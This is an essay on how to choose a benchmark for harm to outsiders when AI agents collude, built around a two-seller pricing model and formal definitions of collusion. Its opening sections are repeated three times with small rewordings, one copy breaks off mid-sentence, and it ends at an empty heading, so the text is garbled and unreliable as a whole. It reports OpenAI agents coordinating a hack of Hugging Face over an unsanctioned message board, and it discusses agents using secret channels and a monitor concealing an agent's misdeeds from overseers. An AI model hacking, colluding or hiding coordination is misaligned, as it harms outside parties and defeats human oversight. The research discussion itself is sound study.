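# Choosing the benchmark for harm to outsiders when AI agents cooperate

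## What harm to outsiders is measured against

AI agents are programs that choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal. They post prices, place trades, bid in auctions and write code. Agents working in the same place may cooperate, either because someone built them to or because they benefit from it. Often this is good for everyone, but sometimes the agents gain while someone else loses, which is usually called collusion. In the standard example, which predates computers, firms that ought to compete keep their prices high together, and their customers pay more.

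Those customers are outsiders, meaning anyone who is affected by the agents' cooperation but is not a party to it. Rival sellers and other traders can be outsiders too. Saying that outsiders lost something means comparing what happened with an alternative that did not happen, called the benchmark. Several benchmarks are in use, and the choice between them affects more than the size of the loss. Even in a market with only two sellers, the same price can be a harm under one benchmark and a benefit under another.

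### One market and one price

Two sellers offer similar products. Each unit costs its seller 1 to supply. A potential buyer takes one unit from one of the sellers, or buys nothing. If the sellers charge $p_1$ and $p_2$, the share of potential buyers who choose seller $i$ is

$$s_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{1 + e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}}$$

The 2 is roughly what the product is worth to a typical buyer. The 0.25 measures how much tastes differ. If it were close to zero, nearly everyone would run to whichever seller was a hair cheaper; at 0.25, a seller that charges slightly more than its rival keeps a good part of its customers. The 1 in the denominator stands for buying nothing. (The numbers are those of a 2020 experiment in which Calvano and colleagues set self-learning pricing programs against each other.)

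Now suppose that AI agents set both prices, and that both settle at 1.70. Are the buyers worse off for it?

That question needs a measure of how well off buyers are. Consumer surplus is what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they paid: someone who would have gone up to 2.30 and pays 1.70 has a surplus of 0.60. With demand of the form above, the average surplus per potential buyer is 0.25 times the natural logarithm of the denominator. Those who buy nothing count as zero. At 1.70 the denominator is 7.64, its logarithm is 2.03, and the surplus is 0.508. The harm is then

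$$\text{harm} = \text{consumer surplus under the benchmark} - \text{consumer surplus observed}$$

The number is positive if buyers lost and negative if they gained. The 0.508 is fixed, and here are five ways to choose the other term.

The sellers might have charged what the product cost them, 1.00, and made no profit.

The sellers might instead have competed, each pursuing its own profit. Economists usually make this precise with the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only its own choice. In a single round of this market, the equilibrium (called the one-shot Nash equilibrium) is a price of 1.473 from each seller, and each earns 0.223 per potential buyer. If one seller alone cuts its price to 1.40, it wins customers but makes less on each, and its profit falls to 0.218. If it alone raises its price to 1.55, it makes more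 on each sale but loses customers, and its profit also falls to 0.218. Economists usually call a price above the equilibrium price "supracompetitive".

A single owner of both sellers would charge more, 1.925, because a customer who switches from one product to the other is still the owner's customer. This is the joint-profit maximum, also called the monopoly outcome. Some textbooks equate it with collusion. LibreTexts' *Cooperative Strategy (Collusion)* treats the collusive solution as whatever gives the players the best joint result, as when two prisoners minimize their combined sentence. The prisoners' payoff table includes no outsider. By that standard, the sellers charging 1.70 have only partly colluded, since each earns 0.304 instead of the available 0.337.

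The remaining two alternatives remove one or both sellers. A single seller would have charged 1.802, and with no sellers there would have been nothing to buy.

The table shows the outcomes computed from the two formulas. Profits and surplus are per potential buyer, and the differences in the last column were calculated before rounding.

| Outcome | Price | Potential buyers who buy nothing | Profit per seller | Consumer surplus | Harm at 1.70 with this benchmark |
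|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price at cost | 1.000 | 0.9% | 0 | 1.176 | 0.667 |
| One-shot Nash equilibrium | 1.473 | 5.7% | 0.223 | 0.715 | 0.207 |
| Observed price | 1.700 | 13.1% | 0.304 | 0.508 | – |
| Joint-profit maximum | 1.925 | 27.0% | 0.337 | 0.327 | −0.181 |
| One seller alone | 1.802 | 31.2% | 0.552 | 0.291 | −0.217 |
| No sellers | – | 100% | – | 0 | −0.508 |

Buyers pay 1.70 whichever row is the benchmark. Compared with pricing at cost, they lose 0.667, which is more than their entire surplus at 1.70. Compared with the Nash price, they lose 0.207. Nearly all of that loss, 0.197, comes from people who still buy and pay 0.227 more per unit. The remaining 0.009 or so is the loss to people who no longer buy because of the higher price. Compared with a single owner, a lone seller or an empty market, buyers are better off.

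Comparing prices rather than surplus works if both sellers are present in both situations. Buyers are then harmed if the benchmark price is below 1.70 and benefit if it is above. The comparison fails when the number of sellers changes. A lone seller charges less than the owner of both would (1.802 against 1.925), yet buyers are worse off with the lone seller because some of them preferred the product that is no longer available.

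### What the definitions fix and what they leave open

Researchers who work on AI agents have offered several definitions of collusion, but none specifies which benchmark to measure harm to outsiders against.

The most exact definition of collusion comes from Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*. They use a partially observable stochastic game, in which agents act over many steps, chance affects what happens, and each agent sees only some of what is going on. A policy is an agent's rule for turning what it has seen into an action, and a joint policy is a set of these rules, one for each agent. As *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) recounts their reasoning, the everyday notion of collusion has three parts: a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and mutual benefit at someone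 else's expense. Foxabbott and colleagues kept only the third. They dropped secrecy because the harm occurs whether or not the agents hide, and intention because they did not want to assume that artificial systems have any.

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, write out the conditions. Let $U^k(\pi)$ be the total reward that agent $k$ can expect under joint policy $\pi$, with later rewards discounted. A joint policy $\pi'$ is weakly collusive relative to a baseline $\pi$, for colluders $C$ against victims $V$, if and only if

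- $C$ and $V$ have no member in common, $C$ has at least two members and $V$ has at least one;
- $U^j(\pi') > U^j(\pi)$ for every colluder $j$;
- $U^i(\pi') < U^i(\pi)$ for every victim $i$.

Strong collusion requires in addition that $\pi$ and $\pi'$ both be Nash equilibria of the game.

The definition takes two joint policies as its input, so someone has to supply the baseline. Here the two sellers are $C$ and the buyers are $V$, with the buyers' welfare measured by their surplus. Relative to the Nash price of 1.473, a price of 1.70 is weakly collusive, because it raises each seller's profit from 0.223 to 0.304 and lowers the buyers' surplus from 0.715 to 0.508. Relative to the joint-profit maximum it is not, because the sellers earn less and the buyers have more surplus. Relative to an empty market everyone gains, so there is no victim. Relative to a price at cost, 1.00, it is collusive,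 but so is the Nash price, because two sellers who compete out of self-interest and never communicate still earn more than they would at cost and leave buyers with less surplus.

The strong form helps with that last case. Price at cost is not a Nash equilibrium, because a seller earning nothing at 1.00 could earn something by raising its price alone, so 1.00 cannot serve as the baseline. But in a single round 1.70 is not an equilibrium either, because each seller would gain by undercutting the other, so the strong form excludes it too. The only equilibrium is 1.473, which means nothing in the one-round market can be strongly collusive. If the sellers meet repeatedly and care enough about the future, there are a great many equilibria, and 1.70 can be one of them. The strong form has no rule for choosing which of the equilibria that could serve as the baseline should do so.

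The definition also requires the victims to be players in the game, with rewards of their own. Most pricing models represent buyers only as a demand formula like the one above, so an analyst must add them as players before applying the definition. The set of victims, $V$, need not contain every outsider. If cooperation between agents helps ninety-nine outsiders and hurts one, it is weakly collusive against that one, whether the loss is 0.001 or 0.2. The definition therefore tests whether any outsider lost, while consumer surplus adds up the outcomes for all buyers, so the two can easily disagree.

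Zeng and Rudzicz ran games between language-model agents, some of which could accept a secret tool for working together in pairs. Their baseline, $\pi$, is how the agents played when nobody offered the tool, and $\pi'$ is how they played with it. They tested only the weak form, explaining that such agents need not play Nash equilibria and that checking for equilibrium would have required an analysis they did not carry out. The baseline is sensible for a laboratory, where researchers can rerun the game without the tool, but they could not do the same with a market.

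### Handing the benchmark to a judge

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion*, which is about catching collusion by looking inside the models, rejects the utility-based definition for its own purposes. Its main complaint is that the definition presupposes a known utility for every agent, and it is unclear whether language models have anything so coherent. Nor does it much matter, on this view, whether the agents themselves count as better off. What matters is harm as an outside party judges it, typically the operator of the platform. Its example is the case that Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined: in July 2026 OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over a message board that nobody had sanctioned. No agent ended up worse off, and it is hard to say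 in what sense any ended up better off, apart from the goals that OpenAI had set for them. The party that suffered was a company outside the game altogether. (This is a case of the difficulty about victims having to be players, and I think a convincing one would be hard to invent.)

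## What harm to outsiders is measured against

AI agents are programs that choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal, such as posting prices, placing trades, bidding in auctions or writing code. Agents working in the same place may come to cooperate, either because someone built them to or because they benefit from it. Often everyone benefits. Sometimes, though, the agents gain while others lose, which is usually called collusion. In the standard example, firms that ought to compete keep their prices high together, and their customers pay more.

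Those customers are outsiders, a term for anyone who is affected by the agents' cooperation but is not a party to it. Rival sellers and other traders can also be outsiders. When we claim that outsiders lost something, we compare what happened with an alternative that did not happen, called the benchmark. Several benchmarks are in use, and the choice among them can affect whether we find a loss at all, as well as how large it is. Even in a market with two sellers, the same price can be a harm under one benchmark and a benefit under another.

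### One market and one price

Two sellers offer similar products. Each unit costs its seller 1 to supply. A potential buyer takes one unit from one of the sellers, or buys nothing. If the sellers charge $p_1$ and $p_2$, the share of potential buyers who choose seller $i$ is

$$s_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{1 + e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}}$$

The 2 is roughly what the product is worth to a typical buyer. The 0.25 measures how much tastes differ. If it were close to zero, nearly everyone would run to whichever seller was a hair cheaper; at 0.25, a seller that charges slightly more than its rival keeps a good part of its customers. The 1 in the denominator stands for buying nothing. (The numbers are those of a 2020 experiment in which Calvano and colleagues set self-learning pricing programs against each other.)

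Now suppose that AI agents set both prices, and that both settle at 1.70. Are the buyers worse off for it?

That question needs a measure of how well off buyers are. Consumer surplus is what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they paid: someone who would have gone up to 2.30 and pays 1.70 has a surplus of 0.60. With demand of the form above, the average surplus per potential buyer is 0.25 times the natural logarithm of the denominator. Those who buy nothing count as zero. At 1.70 the denominator is 7.64, its logarithm is 2.03, and the surplus is 0.508. The harm is then

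$$\text{harm} = \text{consumer surplus under the benchmark} - \text{consumer surplus observed}$$

The number is positive if buyers lost and negative if they gained. The observed surplus is fixed at 0.508, but there are at least five ways to choose the benchmark it is compared with.

The sellers might have charged what the product cost them, 1.00, and made no profit.

The sellers might instead have competed, each looking after itself. Economists usually define this outcome using the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only its own choice. In a single round of this market, the one-shot Nash equilibrium is a price of 1.473 from each seller, and each earns 0.223 per potential buyer. Neither seller gains by changing its price alone. If it moves to 1.40, it wins customers but makes less on each of them, and if it moves to 1.55,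 it makes more on each sale but loses customers. In both cases its profit falls to 0.218. A price above the one-shot Nash price is called "supracompetitive".

A single owner of both sellers would charge more, 1.925, because customers who switch from one product to the other still buy from the same owner. This is the joint-profit maximum, or monopoly outcome. Some textbooks equate it with collusion. LibreTexts' *Cooperative Strategy (Collusion)*, for example, defines the collusive solution as whatever gives the players the best joint result, as when two prisoners keep their combined sentence as short as possible. The prisoners' payoff table includes no outsider. By that standard, the sellers charging 1.70 have colluded only partially, since each earns 0.304 when 0.337 was available.

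In the remaining two alternatives, one or both sellers are absent. A single seller would have charged 1.802, and with no sellers there would have been nothing to buy.

We calculated the figures below ourselves from the two formulas. Profits and surplus are per potential buyer, and we took the differences in the last column before rounding.

| Outcome | Price | Potential buyers who buy nothing | Profit per seller | Consumer surplus | Harm at 1.70 with this benchmark |
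|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price at cost | 1.000 | 0.9% | 0 | 1.176 | 0.667 |
| One-shot Nash equilibrium | 1.473 | 5.7% | 0.223 | 0.715 | 0.207 |
| Observed price | 1.700 | 13.1% | 0.304 | 0.508 | – |
| Joint-profit maximum | 1.925 | 27.0% | 0.337 | 0.327 | −0.181 |
| One seller alone | 1.802 | 31.2% | 0.552 | 0.291 | −0.217 |
| No sellers | – | 100% | – | 0 | −0.508 |

Buyers pay 1.70 whichever benchmark is used. Compared with pricing at cost, they lose 0.667, which is more than the surplus they get at 1.70. Compared with the Nash price, they lose 0.207. Of that, 0.197 comes from people who still buy and pay 0.227 more per unit, and about 0.009 comes from people who stopped buying because of the higher price. Compared with a single owner, a lone seller or an empty market, buyers are better off.

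Comparing prices instead of surplus works when both sellers are present in both situations and charge the same price as each other. Any benchmark price below 1.70 then gives harm, and any above it gives a benefit. Comparing prices can mislead when the number of sellers changes. A lone seller charges less than an owner of both products would (1.802 against 1.925), but buyers are worse off with the lone seller because some of them preferred the product that is no longer available.

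### What the definitions fix and what they leave open

Researchers who work on AI agents have offered several definitions of collusion, but these leave the choice of benchmark to whoever applies them.

The most exact definition of collusion comes from Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*. Their setting is the partially observable stochastic game, in which agents act over many steps, chance plays a part and each agent sees only some of what is happening. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it has seen, and a joint policy is a set of policies, one for each agent. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) recounts their reasoning. The everyday notion of collusion has three parts: a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and mutual benefit at someone else's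 expense. Foxabbott and colleagues kept only the mutual benefit at someone else's expense. They dropped secrecy because the harm occurs whether or not the agents hide, and intention because they did not want to assume that artificial systems have any.

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, write out the conditions. Let $U^k(\pi)$ be the total reward that agent $k$ can expect under joint policy $\pi$, with later rewards discounted. A joint policy $\pi'$ is weakly collusive relative to a baseline $\pi$, for colluders $C$ against victims $V$, if and only if

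- $C$ and $V$ have no member in common, $C$ has at least two members and $V$ has at least one;
- $U^j(\pi') > U^j(\pi)$ for every colluder $j$;
- $U^i(\pi') < U^i(\pi)$ for every victim $i$.

Strong collusion requires in addition that $\pi$ and $\pi'$ both be Nash equilibria of the game.

The definition compares two joint policies, so someone has to choose the baseline. Here $C$ is the two sellers and $V$ is the buyers, whose payoff is their surplus. Relative to the Nash price of 1.473, a price of 1.70 is weakly collusive because it raises each seller's profit from 0.223 to 0.304 and lowers the buyers' surplus from 0.715 to 0.508. Relative to the joint-profit maximum, it is not, because the sellers earn less and the buyers get more surplus. Relative to an empty market, everyone gains, so there is no victim. Relative to a price at cost, 1.70 is collusive, but so is the Nash price, since even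 sellers who compete in their own interest and never communicate make a profit at the buyers' expense that they would not make at 1.00.

The strong form deals with that last case. Price at cost is not a Nash equilibrium, because a seller earning nothing at 1.00 could earn something by raising its price alone, so 1.00 cannot be the baseline. But 1.70 is not an equilibrium in a single round either, because each seller would gain by undercutting the other, so the strong form excludes it too. Since 1.473 is the only equilibrium, nothing in the one-round market can be strongly collusive. If the sellers meet repeatedly and care enough about the future, 1.70 can be an equilibrium, but a great many other equilibria could then serve as the baseline, and the strong form has no rule for choosing among them.

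The definition requires victims to be players in the game, with rewards of their own. The two-seller market represents buyers only through a demand formula, so an analyst must add them as players before applying the definition. The victim set $V$ need not contain every outsider. If cooperation between agents helps ninety-nine outsiders and hurts one, it is weakly collusive against that one, and the inequalities hold for a loss of 0.001 as well as for a loss of 0.2. The definition therefore tests whether somebody lost, while consumer surplus adds up the effects on all buyers, so the two can easily give different results.

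Zeng and Rudzicz ran games between language-model agents, some of which could accept a secret tool for working together in pairs. Their baseline $\pi$ is how the agents played when nobody offered them the tool, and $\pi'$ is how they played with it. They tested only the weak form, explaining that such agents need not play Nash equilibria and that checking for equilibrium would have required an analysis they did not carry out. Their baseline is sensible in a laboratory, where researchers can rerun the game without the tool, but nobody can rerun a market in this way.

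### Leaving the benchmark to a judge

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, which looks inside models to catch collusion, rejects the utility-based definition for its own purposes. Its main objection is that the definition assumes a known utility for every agent, and it is unclear whether language models have coherent utilities. The paper instead focuses on harm as judged by an outside party, typically the platform's operator, and treats whether the agents count as better off as largely irrelevant.

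The example is an incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI agents used a message board that nobody had authorized to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated the incident on OpenAI's premises and reported on it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). No agent ended up worse off, and it is hard to say in what sense any ended up better off, except by the goals that OpenAI had set for them. The harm fell on Hugging Face, which was not one of the cooperating parties.

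The replacement definition gives each agent two possible actions, a socially beneficial one and a self-interested, collusive one. A group of two or more agents colludes if its members have all communicated with one another and all take the collusive action. Communication includes sending messages through intermediaries and even just observing what other agents did earlier. A stricter version adds a causal test, which requires that the agent would not have taken the collusive action if one of the messages had been removed. A looser version based on correlation replaces the stricter one, because events cannot always be rerun without the message.

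This is adequate for the experiments in that work. Four agents on a committee vote between two options, and some of them are instructed to steer the vote towards a bad option. The experimenters know which option is bad because they chose it. In the two-seller market, nobody has chosen a bad option, so someone needs a benchmark to decide that 1.70 is a collusive action and 1.473 is not. The communication condition doesn't distinguish the two prices either, because sellers who can see each other's past prices satisfy it at any price they choose.

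In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) are more open about the judgement involved. Hammond also contributed to the 2023 definition. They observe that collusion has no universal definition, that the word generally refers to secretive cooperation at the expense of others, and that the classic cases also break a law, rule or ethical standard. For AI, they define it more widely, as cooperation between AI systems where cooperation is "undesirable". One reason is that it is hard to credit a simple trading program with an intention to collude, and existing law may not cover what it does. Another is that agents might share an interest from the start, with no competition to overcome, and still work together towards something that nobody else wants. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Collusion*, a page describing research it would like to fund, defines the term in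 almost the same way, as "undesired cooperation".

As a way of marking out a field of research this seems fine to me or anyone

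## What harm to outsiders is measured against

AI agents are programs that choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal. They post prices, place trades, bid in auctions and write code. Agents working in the same place may come to cooperate, either because someone built them to or because they benefit from it. Often this cooperation benefits everyone. Sometimes, though, it benefits the agents and harms others, which is usually called collusion. The standard example, which predates computers, is firms that ought to compete but together keep their prices high, so their customers pay more.

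Those customers are outsiders, meaning people who are affected by the agents' cooperation but are not party to it. Outsiders can include rival sellers and other traders as well as buyers. A claim that outsiders lost something compares what happened with an alternative that did not happen, called the benchmark. Several benchmarks are in use, and the choice between them can affect whether there was a loss at all, as well as its size. Even in a market with two sellers, the same price can be a harm under one benchmark and a benefit under another.

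### One market and one price

Two sellers offer similar products. Each unit costs its seller 1 to supply. A potential buyer takes one unit from one of the sellers, or buys nothing. If the sellers charge $p_1$ and $p_2$, the share of potential buyers who choose seller $i$ is

$$s_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{1 + e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}}$$

The 2 is roughly what the product is worth to a typical buyer. The 0.25 measures how much tastes differ. If it were close to zero, nearly everyone would run to whichever seller was a hair cheaper; at 0.25, a seller that charges slightly more than its rival keeps a good part of its customers. The 1 in the denominator stands for buying nothing. (The numbers are those of a 2020 experiment in which Calvano and colleagues set self-learning pricing programs against each other.)

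Now suppose that AI agents set both prices, and that both settle at 1.70. Are the buyers worse off for it?

That question needs a measure of how well off buyers are. Consumer surplus is what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they paid: someone who would have gone up to 2.30 and pays 1.70 has a surplus of 0.60. With demand of the form above, the average surplus per potential buyer is 0.25 times the natural logarithm of the denominator. Those who buy nothing count as zero. At 1.70 the denominator is 7.64, its logarithm is 2.03, and the surplus is 0.508. The harm is then

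$$\text{harm} = \text{consumer surplus under the benchmark} - \text{consumer surplus observed}$$

A positive number means that buyers lost, and a negative number means that they gained. The observed surplus is fixed at 0.508, but there are at least five ways to choose the other term.

The sellers might have charged what the product cost them, 1.00, and made no profit.

The sellers might instead have competed, each looking after itself. Economists usually define this outcome as a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only its own choice. In the one-shot Nash equilibrium of this market, where the sellers set prices for a single round, both charge 1.473 and each earns 0.223 per potential buyer. A seller that alone cuts its price to 1.40 gains customers but earns less on each, while one that alone raises its price to 1.55 earns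 more on each sale but loses customers. In either case, its profit falls to 0.218 per potential buyer. A price above the equilibrium price is called "supracompetitive".

A single owner of both sellers would charge more, 1.925, because a customer who switches from one product to the other is still the owner's customer. This is the joint-profit maximum, or monopoly outcome. Some textbooks equate it with collusion. LibreTexts' *Cooperative Strategy (Collusion)* describes the collusive solution as whatever gives the players the best joint result. Its example is two prisoners who keep their combined sentence as short as possible, and the payoff table includes no outsider. By that standard, the sellers at 1.70 are only part of the way to collusion, since each earns 0.304 when 0.337 was available.

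The remaining two alternatives remove sellers. A single seller would have charged 1.802, and with no sellers there would have been nothing to buy.

The figures in the table were calculated for this report from the two formulas. Profits and surplus are per potential buyer, and the differences in the last column were calculated before rounding.

| Outcome | Price | Potential buyers who buy nothing | Profit per seller | Consumer surplus | Harm at 1.70 with this benchmark |
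|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price at cost | 1.000 | 0.9% | 0 | 1.176 | 0.667 |
| One-shot Nash equilibrium | 1.473 | 5.7% | 0.223 | 0.715 | 0.207 |
| Observed price | 1.700 | 13.1% | 0.304 | 0.508 | – |
| Joint-profit maximum | 1.925 | 27.0% | 0.337 | 0.327 | −0.181 |
| One seller alone | 1.802 | 31.2% | 0.552 | 0.291 | −0.217 |
| No sellers | – | 100% | – | 0 | −0.508 |

Buyers pay 1.70 whichever row is the benchmark. They have lost 0.667 compared with pricing at cost, which is more than the surplus they actually received. Compared with the Nash price, they have lost 0.207. Of that, 0.197 comes from the extra 0.227 per unit paid by people who still buy, and about 0.009 is the loss to people who stopped buying because of the higher price. Buyers are better off than they would be with a single owner, a lone seller or an empty market.

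Comparing prices gives the same answer as comparing surplus if both sellers are present in both situations and charge the same price as each other. Buyers are then harmed if the benchmark price is below 1.70 and benefit if it is above. Comparing prices can mislead when the number of sellers changes. A lone seller charges less than the owner of both products would (1.802 against 1.925), yet buyers are worse off with the lone seller because some of them preferred the missing product.

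### What the definitions fix and what they leave open

Researchers who work on AI agents have offered several definitions of collusion, but none specifies which benchmark to use for harm to outsiders, so whoever applies a definition has to choose one.

The most exact definition of collusion comes from Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*. They use partially observable stochastic games, in which agents act over many steps, chance plays a part, and each agent sees only some of what is going on. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing an action based on what it has seen, and a joint policy is a set of policies, one for every agent. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) recounts their reasoning, which begins with the everyday notion of collusion as a secret agreement, an intention to work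 together, and mutual benefit at someone else's expense. Foxabbott and colleagues dropped secrecy because the harm occurs whether or not the agents hide, and intention because they did not want to assume that artificial systems have any. Their definition therefore keeps only mutual benefit at someone else's expense.

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, write out the conditions. Let $U^k(\pi)$ be the total reward that agent $k$ can expect under joint policy $\pi$, with later rewards discounted. A joint policy $\pi'$ is weakly collusive relative to a baseline $\pi$, for colluders $C$ against victims $V$, if and only if

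- $C$ and $V$ have no member in common, $C$ has at least two members and $V$ has at least one;
- $U^j(\pi') > U^j(\pi)$ for every colluder $j$;
- $U^i(\pi') < U^i(\pi)$ for every victim $i$.

Strong collusion requires in addition that $\pi$ and $\pi'$ both be Nash equilibria of the game.

The definition compares two joint policies, so whoever applies it must choose the baseline. Suppose the two sellers are $C$ and the buyers are $V$. Relative to the Nash price of 1.473, a price of 1.70 is weakly collusive, because each seller's profit rises from 0.223 to 0.304 and the buyers' surplus falls from 0.715 to 0.508. Relative to the joint-profit maximum, it is not collusive, because the sellers earn less and the buyers get more surplus. Relative to an empty market, everyone gains, so there is no victim. Relative to pricing at cost, 1.70 is collusive, but so is the Nash price. Sellers who compete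 in their own interest and have never communicated still earn a profit that they would not earn at 1.00, and the buyers get less surplus as a result.

The strong form deals with that last case. Pricing at cost, 1.00, is not a Nash equilibrium, because a seller earning nothing could earn something by raising its price alone, so 1.00 cannot serve as the baseline. But in a single round 1.70 is not an equilibrium either, because each seller would gain by undercutting the other, so it is excluded too. With 1.473 as the only equilibrium, nothing in the one-round market can be strongly collusive. If the sellers meet repeatedly and care enough about the future, 1.70 can be an equilibrium, but so can a great many other outcomes. Any of these equilibria could be the baseline, and the strong form has no rule for choosing among them.

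The definition requires the victims to be players in the game, with rewards of their own. Buyers in the two-seller market appear only as a demand formula, so an analyst must add them as players before applying the definition. $V$ also need not contain every outsider. If cooperation between agents helps ninety-nine outsiders and hurts one, it is weakly collusive against that one, and the inequalities hold whether the loss is 0.001 or 0.2. The definition therefore tests whether anyone lost, while consumer surplus adds up the gains and losses of all buyers, so the two can easily disagree.

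Zeng and Rudzicz ran games between language-model agents, some of which could accept a secret tool for working together in pairs. Their baseline, $\pi$, is how the agents played when nobody offered the tool, and $\pi'$ is how they played with it. They tested only the weak form, on the grounds that such agents need not play Nash equilibria and that checking for equilibrium would have required an analysis they did not carry out. Their baseline is sensible in a laboratory, where researchers can run the game again without the tool, but nobody can rerun a market that way.

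### Leaving the benchmark to a judge

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* studies how to catch collusion by looking inside the models. For that purpose, it rejects the utility-based definition, mainly because the definition assumes a known utility for every agent, and it is unclear whether language models have anything so coherent. On the paper's view, harm is judged by an outside party, typically the platform's operator, and whether the agents are better off matters little.

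The example is an incident from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident on OpenAI's premises in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. No agent ended up worse off, and it is hard to say how any ended up better off, except by the goals OpenAI had set for them. The hack harmed Hugging Face, a company outside the game.

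The replacement definition gives each agent two possible actions, a socially beneficial one and a self-interested, collusive one. A group of two or more colludes if its members have all communicated with one another and all take the collusive action. Communication includes messages passed through intermediaries and observation of what other agents did earlier. A stricter version adds a causal test, which requires that the agent would not have taken the collusive action if one of the messages had been removed. A looser version based on correlation replaces it, because the events cannot always be rerun without the message.

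This is adequate for the experiments in that work, where four agents on a committee vote between two options and some are instructed to steer the vote towards the bad one. The experimenters know which option is bad because they chose it. In the two-seller market, nobody has designated a bad price in advance, so someone must first decide that 1.70 is a collusive action and 1.473 is not, which requires a benchmark. The communication condition does not distinguish the two prices either, because sellers who can see each other's past prices satisfy it at any price they choose.

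Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, are more open about the judgement involved. (Hammond also co-wrote the 2023 definition.) They note that collusion has no universal definition, that the word generally refers to secretive cooperation at the expense of others, and that most classic cases also break some law, rule or ethical standard. For AI they use a wider definition, cooperation between systems where cooperation is "undesirable", because it is hard to say that a simple trading program intends to collude, and existing law may not cover what it does. Agents might also share an interest from the start, with no competition to overcome, and still work together towards something nobody else wants. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Collusion*, a page describing research the foundation would like to fund, defines the term in almost the same way, as "undesired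 cooperation".

This definition marks out a field of research well enough, but to serve as a measure it must also specify who finds the outcome undesired and what the outcome is compared with. The sellers, for example, don't object to a price of 1.70, though they might have preferred 1.925.

One way to fill the first blank is to name the system's designer. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) defines collusion as secret coordination that departs from the rules the designer intended and benefits the colluders at the expense of others. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing agents whose job is to cooperate, also uses the system's intended objective as its benchmark. Its opening example is a classroom in which agents use a secret channel to pursue delinquency on the side. This approach works when the designer's aims are decent, but a market of independent sellers has no designer, and a designer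 can want the wrong thing. An owner who built both pricing agents to maximise joint profit would see nothing wrong with 1.925 and would consider 1.70 underperformance.

### The quarrel over the word

After the Hugging Face incident, the word "collusion" itself came into dispute. In an online debate in 2026, one participant objected to the utility-based definition on the grounds that everyone thinks of themselves as the victim. Suppose that an AI agent tries to break into a data centre, and a second AI system monitoring it alerts a human auditor, who helps get the agent shut down. Compared with a successful break-in, the monitor and the auditor are better off and the agent is worse off, so under that definition they have colluded against the agent. The participant concluded that there is no neutral notion of collusion, and that the word means cooperation we do not like. Price-fixing fits this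 pattern. Firms that keep prices high are colluding relative to the competition their customers expected, but from the firms' point of view they have merely solved a coordination problem.

The data-centre example gives an absurd verdict because its baseline is a successful break-in. If the baseline is instead a world in which the agent never attempted the break-in, the monitor and the auditor are no better off than they would have been, so the condition on colluders fails and the verdict no longer follows. A successful break-in is a poor baseline because the intruder was never entitled to it, and an inequality between utilities cannot express entitlement.

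Another participant replied that the dictionary definition of collusion, a secret agreement, already settled the matter. By that definition, agents that divide up a large coding task are cooperating, since they would willingly tell an outsider what they are doing, while agents that want to keep their message board hidden are colluding. A monitor colludes with an agent against the human overseer if it keeps quiet about the agent's misdeeds, but not if it reports them and tells the agent that it is doing so.

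The secrecy test for collusion has awkward cases on both sides. Friends planning a surprise party keep it secret, and nobody accuses them of collusion. According to the investigators, the agents in the Hugging Face incident only rarely reasoned about evading detection by humans, yet people still called what they did collusion. The test is still defensible on practical grounds, because as long as humans hold more power than AI systems, the most dangerous kinds of coordination will have to be secret.

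Secrecy, however, does not determine how much harm an agreement does. Measured against the Nash price of 1.473, two sellers who both charge 1.70 cost buyers 0.207, whether they announce the price publicly or agree on it in secret. A secret agreement to charge 1.473 costs buyers nothing by that benchmark.

A better suggestion in the debate is that the loss must be one that society disallows. When someone helps a friend improve a business plan, the friend's competitors lose by it, but most people would call that fair competition. The competitors have no claim to the profits that a worse plan would have left them, so those profits are not the benchmark. Buyers in the two-seller market may well have a better claim, but it is unclear whether that claim is to the product at cost, to the price that two self-interested sellers would have reached in a single round, or only to something better than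 a monopolist would have offered.

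## The one-shot Nash equilibrium as the benchmark

Experiments with pricing algorithms usually compare prices with the one-shot Nash equilibrium price, which is 1.473 in the two-seller market. Economists call this price competitive, even though the product costs only 1.00 to supply, because each seller is using only the market power it has on its own. Some customers prefer its product and will pay extra for it, so the seller charges more than cost.

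By contrast, both prices stay at 1.70 only as long as neither seller undercuts the other. If one seller charges 1.70, the other earns most by charging 1.571, which raises its profit from 0.304 to 0.321 and cuts its rival's to 0.235. Klein (2020) argues in *(Mis)understanding Algorithmic Collusion* that a program that maximises only the current period's profit cannot learn to threaten retaliation, so in theory it cannot hold prices at a collusive level unless someone has specified it wrongly.

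### Working out the price

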